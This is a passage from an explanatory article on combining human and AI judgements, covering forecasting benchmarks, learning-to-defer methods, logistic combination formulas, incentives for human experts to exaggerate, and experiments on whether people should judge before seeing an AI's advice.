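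To find out, you need human and AI forecasts on the same questions, as in the audits of doctors' decisions. ForecastBench doesn't have them for superforecasters and the newest systems, but Metaculus does.

Two forecasters' raw errors on yes-or-no questions can be highly correlated even when a second opinion is useful, because both forecasts are too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. In the example with different clues, the correlation between the errors is 0.84, even though the clues are unrelated once you know the outcome.

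ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly test skilled generalists on questions about public events. Their results provide little evidence about how well an employee can forecast whether their own company will meet a deadline.

### When someone unsure of the AI can count on a gain

A new model or topic may have no record of past forecasts. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no sensible combining rule is safe for every population of cases. Byun and Wilder ask the narrower question of how much a person has to know about an AI to be certain that using it will help.

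Let *θ* be the true value, *H* the person's best estimate of it from their own information, and *A* the AI's forecast, all measured from their averages. Suppose the person adds a fraction *b* of the AI's forecast to their own. The expected squared error is then

E[(*θ* − *H*)²] − 2*b* Cov(*θ* − *H*, *A*) + *b*² Var(*A*).

When *b* is small, the last term is tiny. The error therefore falls if Cov(*θ* − *H*, *A*) is positive, that is, if the AI's forecast tends to be high when the person's is too low.

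The person in this model knows everything except how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Let δ be the lowest value of Cov(*θ*, *A*) that they consider possible, and let γ be the highest possible covariance between their own error and the AI's. Byun and Wilder prove that some positive *b* guarantees a gain if and only if

γ < δ × Var(*H* | *θ*) / Var(*H*).

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If the two errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, γ is at most zero, so any AI that is certain to be even slightly informative meets the condition. If the errors are positively correlated, the inequality gives the exact point at which a gain can be guaranteed.

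Cov(*θ* − *H*, *A*) equals Cov(*θ*, *A*) − Cov(*H*, *A*), so the inequality means that the person needs to be sure that the AI's forecasts covary more with the truth than with the person's own forecasts. The person can easily measure Cov(*H*, *A*) without waiting for any outcomes, by asking the AI for many forecasts and comparing them with their own.

Suppose the truth has a variance of 1, and the person and the AI each see it with noise that also has a variance of 1. The person sensibly halves what they see to get *H*, which gives them an expected squared error of 0.5. The AI's true covariance with *θ* is 1, but the person is sure only that it is at least 0.8. If the two sources of noise are independent, Cov(*H*, *A*) is 0.5. The person can then guarantee a reduction of

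(0.8 − 0.5)² / Var(*A*) = 0.09 / 2 = 0.045,

or 9% of their error. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8, Cov(*H*, *A*) rises to 0.9, and there is no guaranteed gain at all. The AI is just as accurate as before, but the person can't rule out that it follows their own mistakes more closely than it follows the truth.

Someone who knew the true covariance would still gain in the second case, since 1 is greater than 0.9. Collecting outcomes is therefore most useful when the AI tends to agree with you.

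### What happened with real forecasts

Byun and Wilder measured these correlations in two datasets. In the first, they compared 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 ForecastBench questions with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5. In the second, they compared people's predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments with predictions from the smaller GPT-5-mini.

Researchers also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing the prompt. In the contrarian prompt, they told the model to deliberately go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

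| Data and prompt | AI's error | Correlation with human errors | Human error, recalibrated | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, standard | 0.451 | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.216 | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Experiments, standard | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Experiments, contrarian | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

The contrarian prompt made the AI less accurate, but combining its forecasts with people's reduced the error by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for the standard prompt. However, this was the only one of twelve combinations of prompt and dataset in which the correlation became negative. Byun and Wilder conclude that prompting is an unreliable way to get complementary forecasts, and that developers may have to train models to produce them.

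The ForecastBench rows have a serious problem. Before recalibration, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514. If that is an ordinary Brier score, the experts did worse than they would have by tossing a coin to choose between 0% and 100% on each yes-or-no question, which would score 0.5 on average. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.111 for the superforecasters' median on 498 ForecastBench questions. Individuals do worse than a median, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

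GPT-5's 0.451 is just as strange, and a prompt telling it to be unreasonable cut its error by more than half. That shouldn't happen with sound data. The most likely explanation is a mistake in coding the outcomes or matching them to the forecasts, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. If a question's outcome is recorded backwards, everyone who forecast it sensibly gets a large error in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

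Even without such a mistake, the correlation would be high, because a surprising outcome adds to both people's and the AI's errors. The 0.963 is therefore very weak evidence that people and AI make the same mistakes. The 0.216 from the experiments is more believable and suggests that their errors overlap only modestly when they predict research results. The mathematics doesn't depend on either figure.

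A correlation measured on one topic may not apply to another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the human and AI forecasts on all but one topic, then tested the weights on the remaining topic. For experiments about attitudes to immigration, the error was 0.0029, compared with 0.0005 when they fitted the weights on the same topic. For experiments about how to frame a message, the two errors were almost the same.

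### Mixing AI forecasts with crowds and markets

Direct tests of mixtures are more informative than correlations. Alur and colleagues combined the AIA Forecaster's probabilities with market prices, using the weights that best predicted past outcomes:

| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Mixture | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from busy prediction markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
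| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

In the first row, the AI was less accurate than the market but still improved the market's forecast by about 4% when the two were combined. The confidence interval for the AI's weight is 12% to 47%, so the AI very probably added something. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each at five different dates, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

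In the second row, adding the market price made the AI's forecast slightly worse, but that forecast, which scored 0.075, already used the price. Without the price, the AI scored a worse 0.085. The price was therefore useful, although Alur and colleagues read the second row as a sign that it had nothing to add.

These tests used past events, so a search tool could accidentally return the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that this affected about 1.65% of search results, and their scores hardly changed when they removed the suspicious results. On the 64 live questions, the AI scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but that is too few questions to establish a real difference between them.

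Earlier systems showed similar gains. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) improved a human crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146 by giving an AI system a fifth of the weight. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when they revised their forecasts after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better still. So language models, like the radiologists, can make poor use of a second opinion.

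A second AI is often a poor substitute for a human crowd. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. If three equally accurate models have that correlation, averaging them reduces their squared error by only about 15%. On the same questions, the human crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161 (lower is better), though the models tested weren't specialised forecasting systems like Cassi's.

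Nobody seems to have yet published the most relevant test, which would combine forecasts from today's best AI systems with those of equally accurate superforecasters. Good Judgment recommends using both, and the results with markets make a small gain likely, but its size is unknown.

### Do AI forecasts add anything to the market price?

ForecastBench's market questions come with a price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can get a good Brier score by copying the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and argues that the top systems may be doing much the same.

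*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to a significant result after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because others had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human baseline. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention by topping the same leaderboard. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and their result is based on only 57 questions.

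The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the prices in the busy markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that develops forecasting systems, tests more directly whether a model's forecast adds information to the price. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the model's forecast and measures how much the predictions improve.

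Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the average improvement was about 0.001 nats, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to what actually happened by 0.1%, for example from 60% to 60.06%. Newer models did no better than older ones. For superforecasters in the 2024 round, the improvement was about 0.09 nats, equivalent to raising that probability by 9%.

The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions on a single date, so it could easily be too high. The AI figure is far more precise, but it is an average over standard models, many of which had no search tool. Systems that did their own research scored somewhat higher, although the paper calls this result fragile.

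Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, Good Judgment's forecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was for a time below 90%. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is very little evidence that the forecasters had better judgement.

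So a standard model that has seen the price probably adds almost no information beyond it, though a system that does its own research may add a little. If the AI has read the price, treating its agreement with that price as independent confirmation would be another case of correlation neglect.

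## Dividing cases and combining judgements by formula

People often give an AI's advice the wrong weight, so an organisation may prefer to let a system do the weighing. The system can send some cases to the AI and the rest to a person, or it can collect a probability from each and combine the two with a formula. Dividing the cases saves more of the person's time, but combining the probabilities can use information from both on the same case.

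### Training an AI to pass on cases

The simplest way to divide cases is for the AI to hand over the ones it is unsure about. In rejection learning, which dates from the 1950s, each case handed over carries a fixed penalty *c*, and the AI answers only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident.

A fixed cost takes no account of who gets the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these on, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide anyway. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed cost with the loss from the person's own decision:

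loss = (1 − *s*) × loss from the AI's answer + *s* × loss from the person's answer,

where *s* is 1 if the AI passes the case on and 0 if it answers. ("Deferring" here means that the AI hands a case to a person, the reverse of full deference.)

Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers. In one test, a simulated judge predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The judge had a fact the model lacked, but made extra mistakes about younger defendants and was less accurate than the model overall. The best division of cases between them still did better than either alone, because the model learned to pass more of the older defendants to the judge. However, the judge's extra fact was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer. The test shows that the method can use private information, but not how much real judges have.

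Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the AI or the person answers each case. To minimise errors, the rejector should hand a case to the person when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's. Training requires past cases with the AI's inputs *x*, the person's decision *m* and the true answer *y*, but no record of what the person saw.

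It is hard to train a model on the number of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother substitute. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model divides a total of 100% between three options: "ill", "healthy" and "pass on". If *q* is an option's share, the loss for one past case is

−log *q*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *q*(pass on),

where the square bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Suppose that among patients with similar X-rays, 70% are ill and the doctor is right about 80%. The average loss is lowest when the three shares are in proportion to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which makes them 39%, 17% and 44%. "Pass on" has the largest share, so these patients go to the doctor.

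In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used small photos of ten kinds of object and simulated a typical person from crowdworkers' answers. This person was right 95.2% of the time. The system had the person's answers for only 5,000 photos, so a second model predicted where the person would be wrong on the other 50,000. The system was right 96.3% of the time and decided about half the photos itself. A simpler method, which trained the classifier separately and compared its confidence with the person's estimated accuracy, scored 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

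That simpler method can also produce a less fair system than either party alone. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on detecting offensive tweets, innocent tweets in African-American English were flagged more often than other innocent tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier, 3 for a simulated human, and 45 for the two together. Anyone who divides cases therefore has to check the fairness of the whole system.

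Newer methods choose between several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, with many of these methods, training may fail to find a perfect division of the cases even when the model is capable of one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with limited budgets for experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) with experts who vary.

### What a division leaves out

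When cases are divided, whoever decides a case uses only their own evidence. Sometimes this doesn't increase the loss. In the pneumonia clinic, where a missed case was twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the AI could decide about the unflagged patients and pass the flagged ones to a doctor who reads only the notes. The doctor would treat the patients with a cough, and the loss would be 20, the same as from using both signals perfectly. The AI's flag still affects the outcome because it determines which patients the doctor gets.

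With finer-grained opinions, dividing can waste information. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and take 100 patients whom the AI gives a 30% chance of having it. A doctor who doesn't know the AI's score gives each of them one of three probabilities:

| Doctor's probability | Ill | Healthy | Probability using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| 60% | 9 | 14 | 39% |
| 30% | 9 | 49 | 16% |

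If the AI decides, it calls all 100 patients healthy and makes 30 errors. If the doctor decides, the doctor calls everyone in the first two rows ill and also makes 30 errors. If both probabilities are used, only the patients in the first row are called ill, and there are 25 errors. No way of dividing these patients by the AI's score alone gives fewer than 30 errors.

### Choosing which predictions to reveal

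A doctor who saw the AI's 30% and allowed for it correctly would also make only 25 errors, so it may be worth showing people the AI's score on the cases they get. But they may misuse it, or put in less effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to decide which predictions to reveal, which to withhold and which to act on automatically. (Two of them also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.)

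The method relies on one curve, V(*x*), which is the probability that a person answers correctly after learning that the AI's calibrated probability is *x*. An AI that decides alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone wherever this probability is higher than V(*x*).

The shape of the curve V shows whether to give people precise scores for the remaining cases. Suppose the AI gives half of them 40% and half 60%. The system can reveal each score, which gives an average accuracy of (V(0.4) + V(0.6)) / 2, or report 50% for all of them, which gives V(0.5). If V is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points, revealing the scores is at least as good. If V bulges upwards, reporting 50% can be better. V could bulge upwards if people stop making an effort when they see a confident score.

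Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows V and how often the AI gives each score needs no other information about how people behave. They estimated V in July 2024 by asking 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false. People could search the web and saw a probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had no internet access. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave one below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone. The estimated V was roughly convex, so the best policy was to let the AI decide those confident cases and show people its exact probability on the rest.

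They then tested five policies on 2,000 new people:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
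| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with it | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone scored 73.3%, so human input helped. But once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions added almost nothing, as in the division estimated for radiologists. The last two policies also more than halved the time people spent.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a formula combining people's reported probabilities with the AI's would have scored 75.3%, about the same as the best division of cases. People reported their probabilities after seeing the AI's, so independent reports might have been more useful. Even so, the result is a reason to try a simple division before building a complicated system for combining judgements.

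The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases it covers. This can fail when the person's signals and the AI's are dependent. For example, a person might always notice exactly what the AI notices. If the system reports 50% for cases where the AI is completely unsure, this person is unsure too and is right half the time. If it reports 50% for an equal mix of cases where the AI is certain the answer is "true" and cases where it is certain the answer is "false", the person is always right.

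In the experiment, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's, given the truth, was only 0.13 to 0.20. People without the AI still did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were slightly easier for them too. The correlation is probably much higher between a radiologist and a classifier that use the same image. A hospital should therefore test any new kind of message on its radiologists before relying on predictions from V.

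### Adding up the evidence with a formula

A logistic formula combines the two probabilities on every case. To use one, you:

1. Get a probability from the person before they see the AI's.
2. Convert both probabilities to log-odds.
3. Multiply each by a weight and add the results, along with a constant.
4. Convert the total back to a probability.

In symbols,

log-odds(combined) = *k* + *w*ₐ × log-odds(AI) + *w*ₕ × log-odds(human).

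Suppose the prior is even, the AI gives a probability of 0.30 and the human gives 0.80. The AI's log-odds are log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, and the human's are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If both are calibrated and their evidence is independent given the truth, both weights are 1 and the constant is 0. The combined log-odds are 0.54, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63. This is the first row of the table of 100 patients.

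Now suppose that past cases give weights of 0.9 for the AI and 0.4 for the human, with the constant still 0. The total is

0.9 × (−0.85) + 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.21,

which is a probability of 0.45. If the threshold is 1/2, the decision is now the opposite. To reverse the AI's 0.30 with these weights, the human would have to say at least 0.87.

If the prior isn't 50%, both probabilities already include it, so adding their log-odds counts it twice. If the evidence is independent, the constant corrects this by subtracting the prior log-odds once.

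Statistical software chooses the weights that would have given the highest probability to the actual outcomes of past cases. A low weight for the human can mean that they exaggerate, that the AI already has much of their evidence, or both, and the weights can be fitted without working out which. But fixed weights allow only for the average overlap between the human's evidence and the AI's, so they may be wrong for unusual kinds of case. They also can't handle signals that are informative only in combination, like the enzyme level and the patient's age, unless the formula includes an extra term that multiplies the two signals.

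### When people improve on a stronger machine

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built an earlier and more elaborate model. They had 145 people and five image classifiers sort noisy photos into 16 categories, and the people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The model assumes that each party has a hidden score for every category, and that the right category tends to score higher. It estimates how strongly each party's scores favour the right category and how correlated the noise in the two parties' scores is, then calculates the most probable answer.

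If the two parties' strengths are *h* and *m*, measured relative to the noise, and the correlation is ρ, the strength of the pair is

√[(*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)].

Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.4 between a person and a machine and about 0.7 between two people or two machines. The formula implies that two equally strong parties are together 20% stronger than either alone at a correlation of 0.4, but only 8% stronger at 0.7. So a person can be a better partner for a machine than a second machine would be, even if the second machine is more accurate than the person.

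Adding a person's judgement to a machine's can improve on that machine alone much more easily than it can beat a pair of machines. At those correlations, the person's signal has to be at least 79% as strong as the machine's to be more useful than a second machine of the same quality. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of machines only when the difference in accuracy between person and machine fell within a narrow band.

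Asking people to rate their confidence also helped. On the noisiest photos, a formula that used only the person's and the machine's answers was right 63.6% of the time, and adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%. Adding the machine's scores and a correction for the typical mistakes of each raised it to 74.8%.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues replaced this model with a logistic formula. Each party's input is its confidence, with a plus or minus sign showing which option it chose. They tested the formula on a task in which language models were slightly better than human experts. Each question showed two versions of a neuroscience study's summary, one real and one with altered results, and the task was to pick the real one. In total, 171 neuroscientists gave 503 answers to 100 questions.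 The language models were three sizes of Llama 2, from 2023.

The three models can form seven teams, counting a single model as a team. Adding a human made all seven more accurate (p < 0.0001). Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model (p < 0.01). Yáñez and colleagues fitted the weights without the question they were testing, so the weights weren't fitted to that question's answer. The seven teams share people, models and questions, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

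The improvement depended on the formula using the person's and the model's confidence. When it counted every answer equally, teams with a human were no longer detectably better than teams without one. On the noisy photos from the earlier study, adding a human also improved every team, but using confidence made no difference there.

The logistic formula was more accurate than the Bayesian model on the neuroscience questions, took seconds to run and needed no interaction term. But Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models and questions for which the machines' lead over people was small, since a much better machine might leave little for people to add. Their result shows that adding a person's judgement can improve on the accuracy of a somewhat stronger machine, but not that neuroscientists would improve on today's best models.

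### Updated models and outdated weights

An AI update can make the fitted weights wrong. Suppose a new version reports 10% in cases where the old one reported 30%, though it has no additional information. If the human's estimate is still 80%, the old weights give 19% instead of 45%. If an update gives the AI access to the patients' notes, the human's weight should fall, because keeping it at 0.4 would count the notes twice.

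A hospital that has kept the old cases can avoid this by running the new model on them and refitting the weights using the stored human judgements and outcomes. The doctors don't have to read the cases again, provided they made those judgements without seeing the old AI's output. The hospital needs cases that the new model wasn't trained on, or the model will seem more accurate than it is.

A division of cases also needs updating. With V, this requires only the new AI's scores on cases with known answers, because the curve describes the people. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, with web search:

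| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements people should decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Predicted gain over the AI alone, in points | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Letting people decide everything with Sol's help would reduce accuracy from 86.4% to a predicted 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would react to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. Sol is probably more accurate than the table shows, because when Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

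### Shading reports to influence the formula

People may change their reports once they know that a formula will use them. Suppose a radiologist believes that a patient has an 80% chance of being ill, and knows that the formula gives their judgement a weight of 0.4. They can get the effect of full weight by reporting 97%. If the AI's estimate is 30%, this raises the combined probability from 45% to 65%. If everyone exaggerates like this, refitting the formula reduces the human weight to 0.16, which gives people a reason to exaggerate even more.

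Experts may also misreport their beliefs to earn a higher weight in future. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) studies formulas that adjust each expert's weight according to their past losses, and shows that whether experts report honestly can depend on how the formula measures loss. If loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, an expert who believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80% has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Reporting 100% reduces that to 0.20. With squared error, which the Brier score uses, the expert minimizes expected loss by reporting 80%.

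Experts scored by squared error may still be tempted to misreport their beliefs. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) gives the example of pollsters who may make risky, extreme forecasts to top a ranking. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues designed weighting rules under which experts do best by reporting their beliefs honestly, at least if they think only one step ahead. On forecasting data from the website FiveThirtyEight, these rules did about as well as standard ones.

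These papers deal with experts who want influence or a good reputation. A doctor who exaggerates because they are worried about a patient has a different motive, and a scoring rule may not outweigh it. Dividing the cases avoids the problem, since whoever gets a case decides it. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues left out systems that collect people's opinions first. A hospital that uses a formula should compare doctors' reports before and after they learn about the formula, and check whether the outcomes they give a 97% chance still happen 97% of the time.

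### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends first on which records exist:

| Arrangement | Records needed, besides outcomes | Human time | If the signals are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | AI's inputs and people's unaided decisions | Only on cases the AI passes on | Still works, but dependence limits the gain |
| Revealing or automating by V | AI's scores and decisions by people who saw them | Only on cases the AI doesn't decide | Test new messages before using them |
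| Logistic formula | Separate probabilities from the person and the AI | On every case it covers | Fit the weights; don't set them to 1 |

The logistic formula has only three numbers to estimate, so several hundred cases may be enough to fit it. Learning to defer usually means training a whole model and probably needs thousands of cases. If nobody has recorded both parties' judgements on the same cases, Peng and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem applies, and the safest policy is to follow whichever party has the better record while collecting those judgements.

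A person's time also costs money. If a reading costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $1,000, asking a person is worthwhile only if it makes the right decision at least one percentage point more likely. A formula may justify that expense on some cases but not others. With the weights above, when the AI's estimate is 2%, a person would have to be 99.98% sure to change the decision, so it is rarely worth asking. When the AI's estimate is 45%, a person's estimate above about 61% would change it. A sensible compromise is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and use the formula on the rest. If too many cases remain, the hospital can rank them by boundary regret.

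Dependence between the signals matters most for the formula. If the person's judgement mostly repeats information the AI already has, its fitted weight will be close to zero, and the hospital can stop paying for their opinion on those cases. Dividing the cases can still be worthwhile if the person is clearly better than the AI at one type, such as X-rays of children. If they aren't, and adding their judgement to the formula doesn't improve on the AI either, the AI should decide alone.

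## Getting what people know into the decision

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person rather than a formula. These organisations have to either help that person use their own knowledge or give that knowledge to the AI before it makes its prediction.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people to predict demand for 20 products while looking at an algorithm's predictions. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm a similar weight whether or not they had valuable private information. This habit, called naive advice weighting, raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

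Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 scarves. The manager knows about a promotion that will add 40 umbrella sales, but knows nothing extra about scarves, so the correct forecasts are 140 and 100. The manager also misreads the sales history and expects 10 too many of each, and so forecasts 150 and 110. Averaging these with the algorithm's forecasts gives 125 and 105. Giving the manager's forecasts a weight of 0.8 would get the umbrellas right but raise the scarves to 108, and no fixed weight gets both right. The manager should instead add 40 to the algorithm's umbrella forecast and leave its scarf forecast unchanged.

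Two more experiments tested remedies. Telling people which features the algorithm used, without revealing its inner workings, cut their prediction error by 25%. Getting people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, instead of averaging, cut error by 34%. If a habit raises error by 20% to 61%, eliminating it would cut error by 17% to 38%. So the remedies may have removed most of the harm, though these figures come from different experiments.

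### What the algorithm has not seen

Let *x* be the algorithm's inputs, *u* the private information and *y* the outcome. The right adjustment to a good algorithm's prediction is

E[*y* | *x*, *u*] − E[*y* | *x*].

To work this out, the manager has to know whether the promotion is already in *x*. If it is, adding 40 counts it twice, and if it isn't, leaving the forecast alone wastes the information. How the algorithm gets from *x* to its prediction matters much less, as long as it uses *x* well.

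Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) noted in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations of an AI's reasoning don't appear to reduce over-reliance on the AI and might even increase it. They attribute this to people rarely analysing each recommendation and instead developing general rules about when to follow the AI. Giving the AI's advice the same weight every time is one such rule.

A list of an AI's inputs doesn't always show what its advice already accounts for. An algorithm without data on the promotion may still have data on the price drop, and have learned that sales rise when the price falls. The manager should then add less than 40. The problem is worse when the person and the AI look at the same thing. The radiologists who showed correlation neglect in the chest X-ray experiment knew that the AI used only the image. They could tell that it hadn't used the patient's history, but not whether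 it had already taken account of a particular shadow.

### Measuring what the AI adds to people's judgement

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman measure how much an AI's output could add to the decisions people already make. In terms of losses, the measure is

lowest loss using the human's decisions − lowest loss using those decisions and the AI's output.

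In the pneumonia clinic, when a missed case is twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the AI's flag adds 10 to the decisions of a doctor who treats everyone with a cough. It adds 16 for a second doctor who hears the cough but treats nobody, because that doctor's decisions carry no information. The cough would also add 10 to the second doctor's decisions, even though the doctor already knows about it. The measure therefore counts information that people have but don't use, as well as information they lack.

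To estimate from past cases how much the AI's output adds to the human's decision, you train one model to predict the outcome from the decision alone and another to predict it from both. You then choose the best action according to each model and compare the average losses. The models need testing on new cases, and their probabilities should be calibrated.

The same idea can be used to explain individual predictions. SHAP, a standard method, divides a prediction among the AI's inputs according to how much each one changes it. ILIV-SHAP instead divides up the value that the prediction adds to the human's judgement. Suppose a prediction uses two inputs and adds 8 points of value. The first input alone would add 6 and the second alone would add 1. The first input therefore adds 6 if it is added first and 7 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 6.5. The second input's share is 1.5.

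Guo's team tested both ideas on 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with an AI. People saw six facts about each house, but the researchers labeled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people understood. Participants saw either no explanation, a SHAP explanation, or SHAP with highlights showing where ILIV-SHAP found information that people lacked.

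| | AI with six facts | AI with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's average error alone | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| Estimated value added to people's guesses, in points | 4.61 | 2.00 |
| Fall in people's error, all conditions, in points | 6.24 | 5.96 |
| Fall in people's error, with highlights, in points | 6.94 | 5.31 |

(People's error could fall by more than the estimated value because the estimate assumes the best possible use of their first guesses, and real people don't achieve that.)

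The highlights helped people using the AI with six facts. Their error fell by 6.94 points with the highlights, compared with 5.88 with SHAP alone and 5.96 with no explanation. The evidence that the measure can pick the better AI is much weaker. If the three groups were about the same size, error must have fallen by about 6.3 points on average for people using the AI with four facts in the two conditions without highlights, slightly more than for people using the AI with six facts. So people seem to have benefited from the extra information only when the interface showed them where it was.

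The researchers also built the gap in knowledge into the task, and they needed a separate set of unaided human guesses to create the highlights. A hospital would need similar records, and its doctors would have their own private information.

The team also applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood test results as the outcome instead of other radiologists' opinions. Each of five image models provided information about the outcome that the radiologists' written reports lacked, and the reports provided information that each model lacked.

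In data on spotting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, people's own judgements about 15%, and their AI-assisted judgements about 30%. The measure assumes the best possible use of each set of judgements, so no formula could recover the missing information from the assisted judgements alone. An organisation should therefore store the AI's prediction and the person's unaided judgement separately.

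### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A person's judgement is unaided only if they commit to it before seeing the AI's. Doraiswamy and Benioff, writing in *Time*, recommend this order for radiologists. This order clearly helps with audits and formulas, but it's less clear that it improves the person's final decision.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if veterinary radiologists record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether photos showed the same face. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often.

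In both studies, people seem to have relied on the AI less without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 70 of them. If committing to an answer first makes the person reject an extra 10% of both the good and the bad advice, they lose 7 correct answers and gain 3. Rejecting more advice in this way would improve their accuracy only if the AI were wrong in most disagreements.

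People who record their own estimates before seeing an AI's advice may still change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who did this moved about halfway towards the AI's advice. That could be too far or not far enough, depending on how good each estimate was.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. In the trial, 70 clinicians worked on written cases with a customised GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources. Those who gave their own answer first scored 82% after consulting the AI, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly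 better on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

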